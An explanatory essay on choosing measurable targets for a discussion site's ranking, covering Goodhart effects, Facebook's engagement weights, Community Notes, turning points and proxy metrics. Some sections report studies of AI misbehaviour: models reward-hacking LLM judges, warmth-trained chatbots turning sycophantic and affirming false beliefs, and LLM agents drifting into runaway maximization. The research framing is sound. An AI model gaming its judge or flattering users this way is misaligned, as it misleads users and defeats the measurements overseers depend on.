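An indicator is more likely to keep its meaning when a system optimizes it if it is a cause or part of the construct rather than an effect of it. Smiling is an effect of happiness, so an app that rewards people for smiling in photographs can produce many more smiles without making anyone happier. Having friends is part of being socially connected, so a program that helps lonely people make friends makes them more connected.

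In *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, Bollen and Bauldry (2011) express the difference with equations. In a simplified form, they are

effect: indicator = a × construct + error

cause: construct = b × indicator + other causes.

A system can raise an effect indicator by increasing its measurement error, without changing the construct. A real one-point increase in a causal indicator raises the construct by b points if the other causes stay the same, where b is the indicator's effect on the construct.

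To tell effect indicators from causal indicators, Bollen and Bauldry suggest imagining a change in the construct and asking whether the indicators would change too, then imagining a change in the indicators and asking whether the construct would change. If people come to feel healthier, they will probably rate their health more highly, so the rating is an effect. A hospital stay may make people feel less healthy, but feeling less healthy doesn't necessarily put them in hospital, so the stay is better treated as a cause.

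| Construct | Effect | Cause or part | How the cause or part can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social connection | Saying that one feels close to others | Time spent with friends and family | They sit together looking at their phones |
| Perceived health | Rating one's own health as good | Having stayed out of hospital | People put off treatment they need |
| Trust between users | Writing as if others are honest | A history of honest sales | Friends record sales that never happened |

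The standard tests of a scale tend to favour effect indicators. Bollen and Bauldry point out that work on reliability and validity usually assumes such indicators. Effects of the same construct should rise and fall together, which gives a high Cronbach's alpha. Its causes need not, since someone may see a lot of family and very few coworkers. In *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, Kruasom (2026) therefore rejects internal consistency as a test of causal indicators and warns that deleting one for statistical reasons can change what the construct means. A designer who borrows the scale with the highest alpha may end up with questions that work well in an anonymous survey but badly as targets.

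Psychologists disagree about whether the causes of a construct should count as measures of it. According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, most authors now reject the idea, while *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) argues for it in what it calls a minority report. Designers can leave that dispute open, because whatever they call an indicator, they need to know whether it influences the construct or is influenced by it.

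### When people respond to the score

An effect indicator can still be a good target if improving the construct is the easiest way to raise it. Exam results are an effect of knowledge, and most students respond to exams by studying, because cheating is risky and guessing rarely works.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines the difference between gaming and improvement in causal terms. Suppose a company prefers programmers who have contributed to open-source software, and applicants notice and contribute more. The rule has improved the applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but it has changed only their applications if good programmers just tend to contribute more. The company would see the same correlation between contributions and skill in its old records either way.

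Miller and colleagues give an example in which the rule rewards only an effect of skill but still improves skill, because people find it easier to change the effect together with a cause of skill than to change the effect alone. Designers therefore have to consider both what causes what and how hard each response would be. Miller and colleagues prove that finding a rule that reliably produces improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal relations between the features and the goal. No amount of data about how people behaved before the rule existed will generally establish those relations without further assumptions or experiments.

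The same indicator may rise through real improvement or through faking. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that people often change an observable feature through something unobserved, so labelling the feature itself "causal" can be meaningless. A user's confirmed sales may rise because she sold ten bicycles or because she invented ten buyers. The label in the table is a reason to prefer sales records to polite wording, but the owners also have to make sales hard to fake.

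### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people. The idea had some basis in a review that Facebook's researchers had published a month earlier. The review separated passive use, such as scrolling through other people's posts, from active use, such as exchanging messages and comments with friends. Passive use tended to go with lower well-being and active use with higher. Facebook also had a commercial motive, because users had been commenting and posting less.

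The company turned the idea into an objective by giving points to different kinds of response. The Wall Street Journal published the initial point values in September 2021, using leaked internal documents.

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before these adjustments, a photograph with 200 likes and two substantial comments scores 260 points, while a provocative article with 10 likes and 20 furious comments scores 610.

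A count of comments includes both comments on a friend's news, which are part of having a social life, and insults aimed at strangers under news articles. The research was about the first kind, but the second is easier for a publisher to generate on demand.

According to the Journal, people outside Facebook noticed quickly. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying, which drew thousands of comments, many attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties may like to blame an algorithm for their tone, but they had little to gain from telling Facebook that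 they had become nastier, and their account matches what the weights rewarded.

Facebook corrected the formula piece by piece. In 2020 it removed a boost for civic and health posts that were likely to be reshared through long chains of users. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. The Washington Post later reported that, according to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content. In August 2021 Facebook said it would rely less on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

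Lars Backstrom, an engineering executive at Facebook, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization. That is fair, but Facebook could have expected this exploit, because angry users comment more readily than users who have nothing to say. The company also judged proposed fixes partly by whether they reduced its count of meaningful interactions, even though the meaning of that count was in doubt.

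### Community Notes and agreement across a divide

Community Notes, which began on Twitter as Birdwatch in 2021, lets volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate the notes. A simple vote would reward whichever side brought more voters, so X looks for notes that are helpful to people who usually disagree with one another.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues described the rating model in the 2022 paper *Birdwatch*. It predicts each rating as

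rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term captures viewpoint. Raters tend to rate a note higher when their fᵤ has the same sign as its fₙ, and lower when the signs differ. The model estimates all of these numbers from past ratings and doesn't require data on anyone's party. In the basic version, X shows a note publicly if iₙ is at least 0.40.

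A simplified case shows how this resists one-sided voting. Suppose that "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the overall average is 0.5, and raters belong to two camps with fᵤ = 1 and fᵤ = −1. The model is penalized for large values, five times as heavily for iₙ as for fₙ, so it attributes support to viewpoint when it can.

| Who rates the note | iₙ | fₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps say "helpful" | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
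| One camp says "helpful", the other "not helpful" | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| Only one camp rates it, and says "helpful" | 0.08 | 0.42 | No |

In the third row, iₙ + fₙ must equal 0.5 to fit the ratings, and the model's penalty is smallest when five-sixths of that total is assigned to viewpoint, fₙ. Another thousand votes from the same camp would leave the result almost unchanged. To fake broad approval, a group would need accounts with a long record of rating like the other side, which takes far more work than a burst of votes.

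Blocking a note is much easier. The 2025 paper *Community Notes are vulnerable to rater bias and manipulation* found in simulations that 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could keep helpful notes from appearing. Requiring agreement also excludes many accurate notes on divisive subjects. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of notes never reached the public, though many of those were presumably poor or unnecessary. Published notes often appear after most people have seen the post. Agreement between opponents is an effect of accuracy, but it can have other causes, such as a mistake both camps share. The division that the model learns may also not be the one that matters for a given post, especially outside the United States.

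Other platforms have adopted the approach anyway. Meta began testing its own Community Notes in the United States in 2025, using X's published algorithm as a starting point. In July 2025, X opened a pilot in which AI systems write notes, but people still rate them. In February 2026, X added collaborative notes, which an AI system drafts and contributors rate and help revise.

A volunteer might write a few notes a week, but an AI system can produce thousands and learn from every rating, which puts a new kind of pressure on the rating model. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a 2025 paper by researchers from X and several universities, proposes training AI writers on this feedback. It also warns that they might learn to write wrong notes that raters find persuasive. Raters who disagree about politics can still be impressed by the same confident tone and long list of links.

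### Language models trained against a judge

Experiments on language models show what happens when the pressure becomes very strong. Developers now often train models with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. An LLM judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge says the answer meets it and 0 if not. A codebook score for trust or partisan animosity would enter training in much the same way.

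Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger model from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers to a separate set of questions. At first both judges' scores rose. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

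The model was learning what the training judge overrated. If the judge had only been too generous by a fixed amount, the two scores would have moved in parallel. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls training harmful when it keeps raising the judge's bias while true quality stalls or falls. A bias that looked small and constant before training can therefore grow to make up most of the score.

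*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined the individual criteria that a model learned to satisfy. It counted a new success as false if the training judge accepted it but three stronger models all rejected it.

| Training judge | False successes, medical | False successes, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
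| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but they were of the same kinds. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or were merely on the right topic. A judge on the discussion site might similarly credit a post that mentions honesty without assuming that anyone is honest.

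A strong judge doesn't make up for a poor rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave strong judges the rubric, the judges preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model, but without a rubric, strong judges preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Its gains came mainly from criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, which are easy to satisfy by adding material. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example of causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be longer, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it informative.

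These experiments used medical and scientific questions and models of modest size, and the "better" score also came from language models, so they don't show how fast a trust or animosity score would fail. A feed is also under less optimization pressure than a model in training, because it can only choose among posts people have already written. The difference shrinks as those people learn what the feed rewards, and it would shrink further if they used AI systems to write their posts.

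### What to look for in an indicator

The owners of the discussion site should prefer indicators that are hard to fake. Anyone can add a friendly sentence to an advertisement, but it is hard to invent a sale that both parties confirm when the buyer has been on the site for years and has bought from many other people. These indicators must also be much harder for fakers to meet than for honest users. If the site required ten confirmed sales before it ranked a newcomer's posts normally, it would deter some fraud but also many decent newcomers.

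Measuring trust in several ways also helps if the measures go wrong in different ways. In the example with 100 posts, averaging two scores with independent noise raises the average true value of the chosen post from 1.8 to 2.0, and averaging four raises it to 2.2. If all four scores come from language models reading the same text, they may share most of their errors, and the chosen post's average true value then stays near 1.8. A mixture of sales records, reader surveys and judgements of the text would be better. Yang and colleagues varied the target itself by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to about 57%. The score still fell by more than 16 points from its peak, so varying the criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead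 repairs weaknesses in a rubric before training begins.

At least one good measure should be kept out of both training and ranking. In both rubric experiments, the problem was not visible in the training judge's own score. The site could reserve its monthly survey and fraud reports for this purpose. The owners should check the parts of a measure as well as the total, since a polarization gap, for example, can shrink because people feel less warmly toward their own party. They should also use the survey sparingly, because using it to choose among many versions of the feed would make it an optimization target too.

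The owners need to measure the relation between score and goal again after launch, because users will have changed what they write. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that testing a recommendation algorithm on a fixed set of data misses how the algorithm changes its own surroundings. Suppose that before launch, readers of posts scoring 5 rated other users' honesty 0.20 points higher than readers of posts scoring 1 did. The owners could repeat that comparison every few months by showing posts that the ranking did not choose to a small random group of users. If the difference has fallen to 0.05, three-quarters of the score's apparent effect on readers has gone. The owners should reduce the score's weight in the ranking until they have a better codebook, even if the average trust score on the site has never been higher.

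## Constructs for which more is not always better

A trust score can rise too far even if it still measures trust. If the discussion site's users trusted one another completely, they would hand over money without checking anything, and fraud would become easy. Trust may therefore be a non-monotonic construct, one that is good up to some level, called its turning point, and harmful beyond it.

### Three situations that look alike

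When raising a score stops helping people, there are three possible reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Situation | Example on the discussion site | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The construct itself becomes harmful | Users trust sellers more than the sellers deserve | Aim for a level instead of a maximum |
| The construct competes with another good | The feed shows so many friendly exchanges that it crowds out local news | Look for a way to have both, or decide how much of each to give up |
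| The measure breaks down at the extreme | Sellers copy trusting phrases, so scores rise but trust does not | Repair or replace the measure |

Strictly, a construct is non-monotonic only if too much of it is itself harmful. A trade-off can produce the same pattern, since users' overall satisfaction may rise and then fall as the feed increases trust. The owners can distinguish the two cases by comparing feeds that carry the same amount of local news but produce different levels of trust. If users are still worse off with more trust, the trust itself is harmful.

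### Trust, disagreement and close ties

Suppose a buyer gains $30 from an honest sale and loses $70 on a fraudulent one. Buying is worthwhile only if the seller is more than 70% likely to be honest. If the feed persuades her to buy, she gains an average of $20 per purchase when sellers are 90% likely to be honest, but loses an average of $10 when they are only 60% likely to be.

The case for a turning point in trust is therefore strong, though it rests more on logic than on data. As long as some people are dishonest, it is possible to trust too many people. Trust in a corrupt court, or in an AI system that is right 80% of the time, can also be too high. But the turning point depends on how trustworthy the other party is, so no survey can find a level of trust that is right everywhere. The owners could choose a different anchor construct for which more is always better, such as how closely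 users' estimates of the risk of fraud match the actual rate.

Whether more political agreement is better is less clear. Stray and colleagues describe disagreement and conflict as basic to democracy, and they think the trouble starts when disagreement hardens into strong loyalty to one's own side and hostility toward the other. The principle is reasonable, but their experiment did not test how much agreement is too much. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* found slightly higher support for political violence among the least polarized people. This resembles a turning point, but a single survey can't show that low polarization caused the higher support. Designers can mostly avoid the question by targeting hostility and leaving disagreement alone.

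Close ties within a group help its members, but they may also leave people with less time for outsiders and less news from elsewhere. This is mainly a trade-off, though there is some experimental evidence of a turning point for one outcome, finding a job. Few people keep close friends mainly for that purpose. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar et al., 2022) analysed experiments in which LinkedIn varied the new contacts it recommended to more than 20 million people. Moderately weak ties helped people change jobs the most when tie strength was measured by the number of shared contacts. There was no such turning point when it was measured by how often people interacted, because the weakest ties then helped most.

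### Whether people can be too happy

Oishi, Diener and Lucas asked in *The Optimum Level of Well-Being* (2007) whether the happiest people do best in life. Their largest dataset was the World Values Survey, in which 118,519 people from 96 countries and regions rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 10. The table shows averages for men at selected levels of satisfaction. The pattern for women was similar.

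| Life satisfaction | Income (1 = poorest tenth of the country, 10 = richest) | Kinds of political action taken (0 to 5) | Kinds of volunteer work (0 to 15) | In a stable relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 68% |
| 5 | 4.22 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 70% |
| 8 | 5.37 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 73% |
| 9 | 5.58 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 76% |
| 10 | 4.88 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 76% |

Income, education and political action were highest among people who answered 8 or 9. Relationships and volunteering did not drop off at the top of the scale. Oishi and colleagues suggest that some dissatisfaction motivates people to study, earn more or protest, whereas contentment helps a relationship last. They do not claim that being very happy is bad, and they stress that very happy people still generally do better than those in the middle.

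The drop in income between 9 and 10 is far too large to be sampling noise, but any of the three explanations could account for it. Complete satisfaction might make people complacent, or happy people may give up some income for other things they value, which would be a trade-off and not a harm.

The measure may also be at fault. *The ‘10 Excess’ Phenomenon in Responses to Survey Questions on Happiness* (Brulé and Veenhoven, 2016) found that in some countries, particularly in Latin America and the Middle East, more people answer 10 than 9, partly because of culture. A 10 may therefore mean different things in different places. This should affect the income result less than the others, because people reported their income relative to their own country. The volunteering figures also look suspicious, because men who gave their lives a 1 reported nearly as much volunteering as those who gave a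 10, and more than those who gave any score in between. Perhaps some people pick extreme answers and also tick a lot of boxes.

Studies that follow people over time address part of this problem. In German and British surveys, Oishi and colleagues averaged each person's life satisfaction over three or four years and compared it with income several years later. The happiest people again earned less than the moderately happy, and the decline was not confined to people who always gave the top answer. An Australian study found the same pattern, but it narrowly missed significance (p = .076). Among Americans who entered mostly elite colleges in 1976, the moderately cheerful later earned the most, except among those from wealthy families, where the most cheerful did. Even for a single outcome, then, the best level of cheerfulness varied between groups.

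Part of the evidence that Oishi and colleagues cited was a mathematical model by Fredrickson and Losada in which people do worse once their positive emotions outnumber negative ones by more than 11.6 to 1. But in 2013, Brown, Sokal and Friedman showed that the model had no valid basis, and the journal that had published it withdrew it in a correction.

Studies fairly consistently find that income peaks below the highest level of happiness, but there is only weak evidence that greater happiness causes the lower income among the happiest people. The exact peak may not matter much for a feed. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations is only 0.06 points. Designers mostly need to know whether slightly more happiness would help people at their present level.

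### Why a curved line does not prove a turning point

Researchers usually look for a turning point by fitting a quadratic curve:

outcome = a + b × construct + c × construct².

If b is positive and c is negative, the quadratic curve y = a + bx + cx² rises, peaks at x = −b/(2c) and then falls. A statistically significant negative c doesn't prove that the outcome itself falls, though many researchers treat it as proof. As Simonsohn (2017) explains in *Two-lines*, a quadratic curve can't rise and then stay flat, so the fitted curve may bend downward even if the real relation only levels off.

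Suppose the site's owners survey equal numbers of users at each level of trust from 1 to 10. Well-being equals trust up to level 5, and everyone above that has a well-being of 5. No one is worse off for trusting more. But the best-fitting quadratic is

well-being = −0.42 + 1.47 × trust − 0.095 × trust²,

which peaks at a trust level of 7.7 and falls by about half a point by level 10. With enough users, the squared term would be highly significant. A team that believed the curve might deliberately reduce trust among users who scored 9.

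Oishi and colleagues fitted a quadratic to the German and British data. Elsewhere they tested whether people at the top fell below a straight line fitted to everyone else. That test has the same weakness as the quadratic. In the invented data, users at level 10 fall 1.4 points below such a line, although their well-being is as high as anyone's. Among the American students, the most cheerful later earned $6,064 less than a straight line predicted, but only $3,463 less than the group just below them.

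Simonsohn's alternative, the two-lines test, fits one straight line to low values of the construct and another to high values. The lines don't have to meet, because each only estimates the average slope in its own range. The data support a turning point if the slopes have opposite signs and each differs significantly from zero. In the invented example, the upper line would be flat, so the data would fail the test.

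The difficult part is deciding where to divide the data. The software first fits a flexible curve to find roughly where the outcome peaks. It then moves the dividing point to give more data to whichever line has the weaker evidence, a step Simonsohn calls the "Robin Hood" procedure. A reader, Yair Heller, found a case where the original version had a false-positive rate of about 20% because the data were noisier on one side than the other. Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that allow for uneven noise.

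In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) applied the two-lines test to a study of 188 workers that had concluded that creativity was highest at moderate AI use. The quadratic term was significant, but the two-lines test found no reliable decline in creativity at high use (p = .81). About 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2 on the 7-point scale for AI use, while fewer than 10% scored above 6. The fitted curve bent down at high use mainly because creativity rose steeply at low use, and the bend disappeared when Simonsohn left out the lowest AI-use scores. The study could still have missed a real decline because it included so few heavy users.

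Passing the two-lines test would show only that the association changes direction. To show that too much of a construct causes harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to several levels of it on both sides of the suspected turning point.

### Warmer chatbots that make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of making chatbots friendlier. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with verifiable answers.

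| Condition | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Questions that invite common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |
| Average across all four tasks | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The warm model sympathizes and agrees, while the original corrects the mistake. Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs. The increase in errors reported in the abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above the average and presumably describes the worse conditions.

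The extra errors don't seem to come from training in general. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. When the team trained three of the models on cold, concise replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Simply instructing a model to be warm increased errors less, and less consistently.

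The published paper is slightly more cautious than the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The new title adds "can" to the claim that warmth reduces accuracy. The preprint tested cold training on only two models, and the difference between the cold and warm versions was significant in about 90% of conditions. With a third model, the share fell to 79%.

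This is a trade-off between warmth and accuracy. It doesn't show that warmth has a turning point, because the main comparison used only two levels of warmth and the team didn't measure whether users were better or worse off overall. If a model could be just as warm without making more errors, there would be no reason to limit its warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's. They don't know whether either approach would preserve both qualities.

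Part of the problem may be how Ibrahim and colleagues defined warmth in practice. They trained models to use "validating language", and a model that learns to validate feelings may also validate claims. They also defined warmth partly by how trustworthy a model's answers make it seem, so warmth training could raise users' trust in a model while making it less accurate, though the study did not measure trust.

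### Objectives that do not reward the maximum

If a construct does have a turning point, the simplest change is to reward closeness to a target level:

loss = (level − target)².

*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) proposes a loss of this kind for an AI agent's internal state. If a variable such as "stress" moves away from its set point, the agent adjusts how fast it learns to bring the variable back. Designers who are unsure of the exact target can use a range instead, with no loss inside the range and a loss that grows with distance outside it.

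A single target can be wrong for nearly everyone. Suppose two equally large groups of users have ideal levels of 4 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal.

| Objective | Loss, ideal of 4 | Loss, ideal of 8 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise everyone to 10 | 36 | 4 | 20 |
| Hold everyone at 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hold each group at its own ideal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

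A common target removes most of the loss without suiting either group. A target range of 4 to 8 could be worse, since the system might hold everyone at one end of it, for an average loss of 8. More generally,

average loss = variance of people's ideals + (common level − average ideal)².

The variance here is 4, and no common target can reduce it. If 80% of users had an ideal of 4, the best common target would be 4.8. The average loss would fall to 2.56, but the minority's loss would be 10.24, sixteen times the majority's.

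Separate targets would reduce the loss further if the owners knew each person's ideal, but they have to estimate it, and the average loss then equals the average squared error of the estimates. In the example with equal groups, separate targets beat a common one only if the typical error is below 2 points. Separate targets also require the site to decide how trusting each user should be, which many users would resent. Squared loss treats overshooting and undershooting as equally bad, although believing a chatbot's wrong medical advice may do much more harm than ignoring its good advice.

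With a reward that levels off, designers don't need to know precisely where the harm begins. They might use

reward = min(level, 6),

so that the system gains nothing by going past 6. A logarithm levels off more gradually, making a rise from 1 to 2 worth as much as one from 4 to 8. Neither formula penalizes overshooting, so the system could still pass the turning point by accident, or because something else it is rewarded for pushes it there. Designers who know that high levels are dangerous can use an upper limit on the construct as a constraint.

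Quantilization is useful when designers don't know where the turning point is. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016). Instead of taking the highest-scoring option, the system picks at random from the top fraction q of a set of options that designers consider reasonably safe. Suppose the owners have 1,000 versions of the feed, and one raises trust so far that fraud becomes widespread. If that version has the highest score, a maximizer chooses it every time. A quantilizer with q = 10% picks at random from the top 100, so it chooses the harmful one 1% of the time. In general, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm from choosing at random among all the options. This limit gives little protection if many of the options were already past the turning point.

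### Whether language-model agents can stay within a range

A correct formula doesn't guarantee that a system will follow it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on simple simulations where the right behaviour is to keep a quantity balanced. Some tasks set a target level for one or more quantities, and exceeding it was as bad as falling short. Others required the model to use a renewable resource sustainably, or to balance several goals, each with diminishing returns. At every step, the model saw the current state and its reward in text, and the reward correctly fell when the model overshot a target.

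The models often began well and then failed in a consistent way, either maximizing a quantity they were supposed to keep at a target or pursuing one goal and neglecting the others. This happened well before the text became too long for them to process, so exceeding that limit doesn't explain the failures. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, a post about the same benchmarks, connect this with an older worry about AI systems that maximize a quantity without limit. The simulations were deliberately simple, and newer models may do better, but the results are a reason to test for many steps, because a short test could end before the failures began.

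Several agents may also exceed a limit together even if each acts sensibly on its own. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies language-model agents that share an energy reserve. Solar or other renewable power refills it by day, and the agents draw on it at night. The reserve doesn't have to stay full, but the agents must not take more than can be replenished. The paper treats overuse as a failure of coordination. A target for each agent's own consumption is not enough here, because the safe amount depends on what the others take.

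These tests concern agents that choose actions step by step, whereas a feed usually ranks posts by a fixed formula. The tests are more relevant if the site's owners let an AI agent adjust the feed's settings each week to keep trust within a range. The owners could then enforce that range with ordinary software outside the model. Once the survey average left the range, the software would block the agent from changing the weight on trust, and a person would have to decide what to do next.

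## Choosing between candidate constructs when none meets every criterion

The owners of the discussion site now have eight criteria and no construct that meets them all. A longer search may not help because some of the criteria conflict.

Constructs that are close to what people care about tend to respond weakly to any one change. Microsoft gives the example of a company's stock price, which matters a great deal to the company but is nearly useless for testing a new feature. The price hardly reacts to small changes in a product, and nobody can observe what it would have been without them. Life satisfaction also responds weakly, because it depends much more on health, family and work than on a social media feed. The number of replies to a post can change within hours, but few people value replies for their own sake.

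Constructs that are easy to rate are often shallow. Two raters will usually agree on whether a post contains an insult, but less often on whether it would make a reader more willing to trust a stranger, which is what the owners want to know. If the owners insist on near-perfect agreement, they may end up with an objective based on insults instead of trust.

The constructs with the most research behind them may not suit a new setting. Researchers have surveyed people for decades about whether most people can be trusted, but those surveys contain no evidence about ranking bicycle advertisements. Online platforms have the same difficulty with measures that worked in past experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts generally agreed that a short-term measure predicts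 long-term results only for the kinds of change where it has been shown to do so before. For example, a platform might find that changes that raise activity after 7 days also raise it after 60 days. If it then sent everyone a notification every seventh day, activity on day 7 would rise, but that rise would probably no longer predict higher activity on day 60.

### A formula for closeness and responsiveness

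Companies that run online experiments have measured the conflict between closeness and responsiveness. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) compared 70 measures across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, using two properties that Alex Deng and Xiaolin Shi described in 2016. Sensitivity is how often a measure shows a statistically significant effect, and directionality is how closely its effects follow the long-term effect on the outcome. The outcome here was the number of daily users. The more sensitive measures generally followed it less closely. The short-term count of daily users followed it most closely and was the least sensitive of the 70.

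Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two properties in one number:

usefulness = r × √s.

A measure's usefulness is r√s, the correlation between its observed effects and the true effects on the outcome. Here r is the correlation, across many experiments, between the true effects on the measure and the true effects on the outcome, and s is the share of the variance in the measure's observed effects that comes from true effects rather than noise. For the outcome itself, r is 1, so its usefulness is √s.

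Suppose the site's owners care about completed exchanges and are considering replies to strangers as a proxy. Exchanges are rare, so in a test with 500 users only 10% of the variation in observed effects on exchanges is real, and the rest is noise. For replies, 80% is real, but the true effects on replies correlate only 0.6 with the true effects on exchanges. With 81 times as many users, the variance of the noise is 81 times smaller. The last column gives the chance that the observed effect has the same sign as the true effect on exchanges, if effects follow bell curves centred on zero.

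| Users in the test | Measure | r | s | Usefulness | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Exchanges | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 60% |
| 500 | Replies | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 68% |
| 40,500 | Exchanges | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 40,500 | Replies | 0.6 | 0.997 | 0.60 | 70% |

In the small test, the owners would make better decisions by looking at replies, even though they care about exchanges. In the large test, they would do better to count exchanges. The two measures are equally useful at about 2,300 users. More data hardly improves decisions based on replies, because the remaining errors come from the imperfect correlation, not from noise.

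The owners may not know r, but they can calculate the threshold it must exceed for a proxy to be more useful than the outcome. That threshold is √(s for the outcome / s for the proxy), which is 0.35 in the small test and 0.95 in the large one.

The megastudy of treatments for partisan animosity gives an idea of how real constructs might perform. If the noise were the same as in the site's small test, the correlations it found would make animosity a better guide than a direct question about undemocratic candidates (0.56), but a worse guide than direct questions about undemocratic practices (0.25) or partisan violence (−0.02). This is only an illustration, because the real noise levels are different and the correlations themselves contain noise. But it suggests that someone worried about violence should ask about violence, however noisy the answers are.

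Tripuraneni and colleagues' data from 307 experiments on a recommendation system show that usefulness can be modest in practice. One measure agreed well with the long-term outcome but was statistically significant in only 6% of experiments, barely more than chance would produce. Another agreed much less well but was significant in 37%, and it was more useful (0.26 against 0.17). The best weighted combination reached only 0.30.

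Designers can sometimes combine measures instead of choosing one. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) proposes basing decisions on a weighted average of the proxy and the outcome, with more weight on the outcome as experiments get larger. He also shows that teams with good proxies should run more and smaller experiments than teams with poor ones. Zito and colleagues advise trying a larger or longer experiment, or one limited to the users a change affects, before looking for a proxy.

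The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop were less enthusiastic about elaborate proxies because they found that the short-term version of the outcome is often hard to beat. At Netflix, for instance, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. But two decisions can match because neither test found anything, so a high rate of matching decisions doesn't show that a measure detects most real effects. The Netflix result is therefore compatible with Zito and colleagues' finding that their combined proxy detected 72% of the significant long-term effects on daily users, while the short-term count detected about 40%.

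### Finding the correlation from past experiments

The formula needs the correlation between true effects, but experimenters only have estimates. The estimates for the proxy and the outcome share errors because they come from the same users. If one group happens to contain more talkative people, it will have more replies and more exchanges even if the feed had no effect, and the two measures will seem to agree. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that the noise in many of their measures had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the outcome.

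Statisticians can estimate this shared error and subtract it. Doing so gives a better estimate of the relation between true effects, but Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, shows that it can also make the best proxy harder to pick. In one of his examples, the true effects of measures A and B have covariances of 1.0 and 0.8 with the outcome. Shared error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so experimenters see 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the shared error shrinks the gap to 0.2 without reducing the random variation between experiments. Experimenters would then need 16 times as many experiments to pick A as reliably as before.

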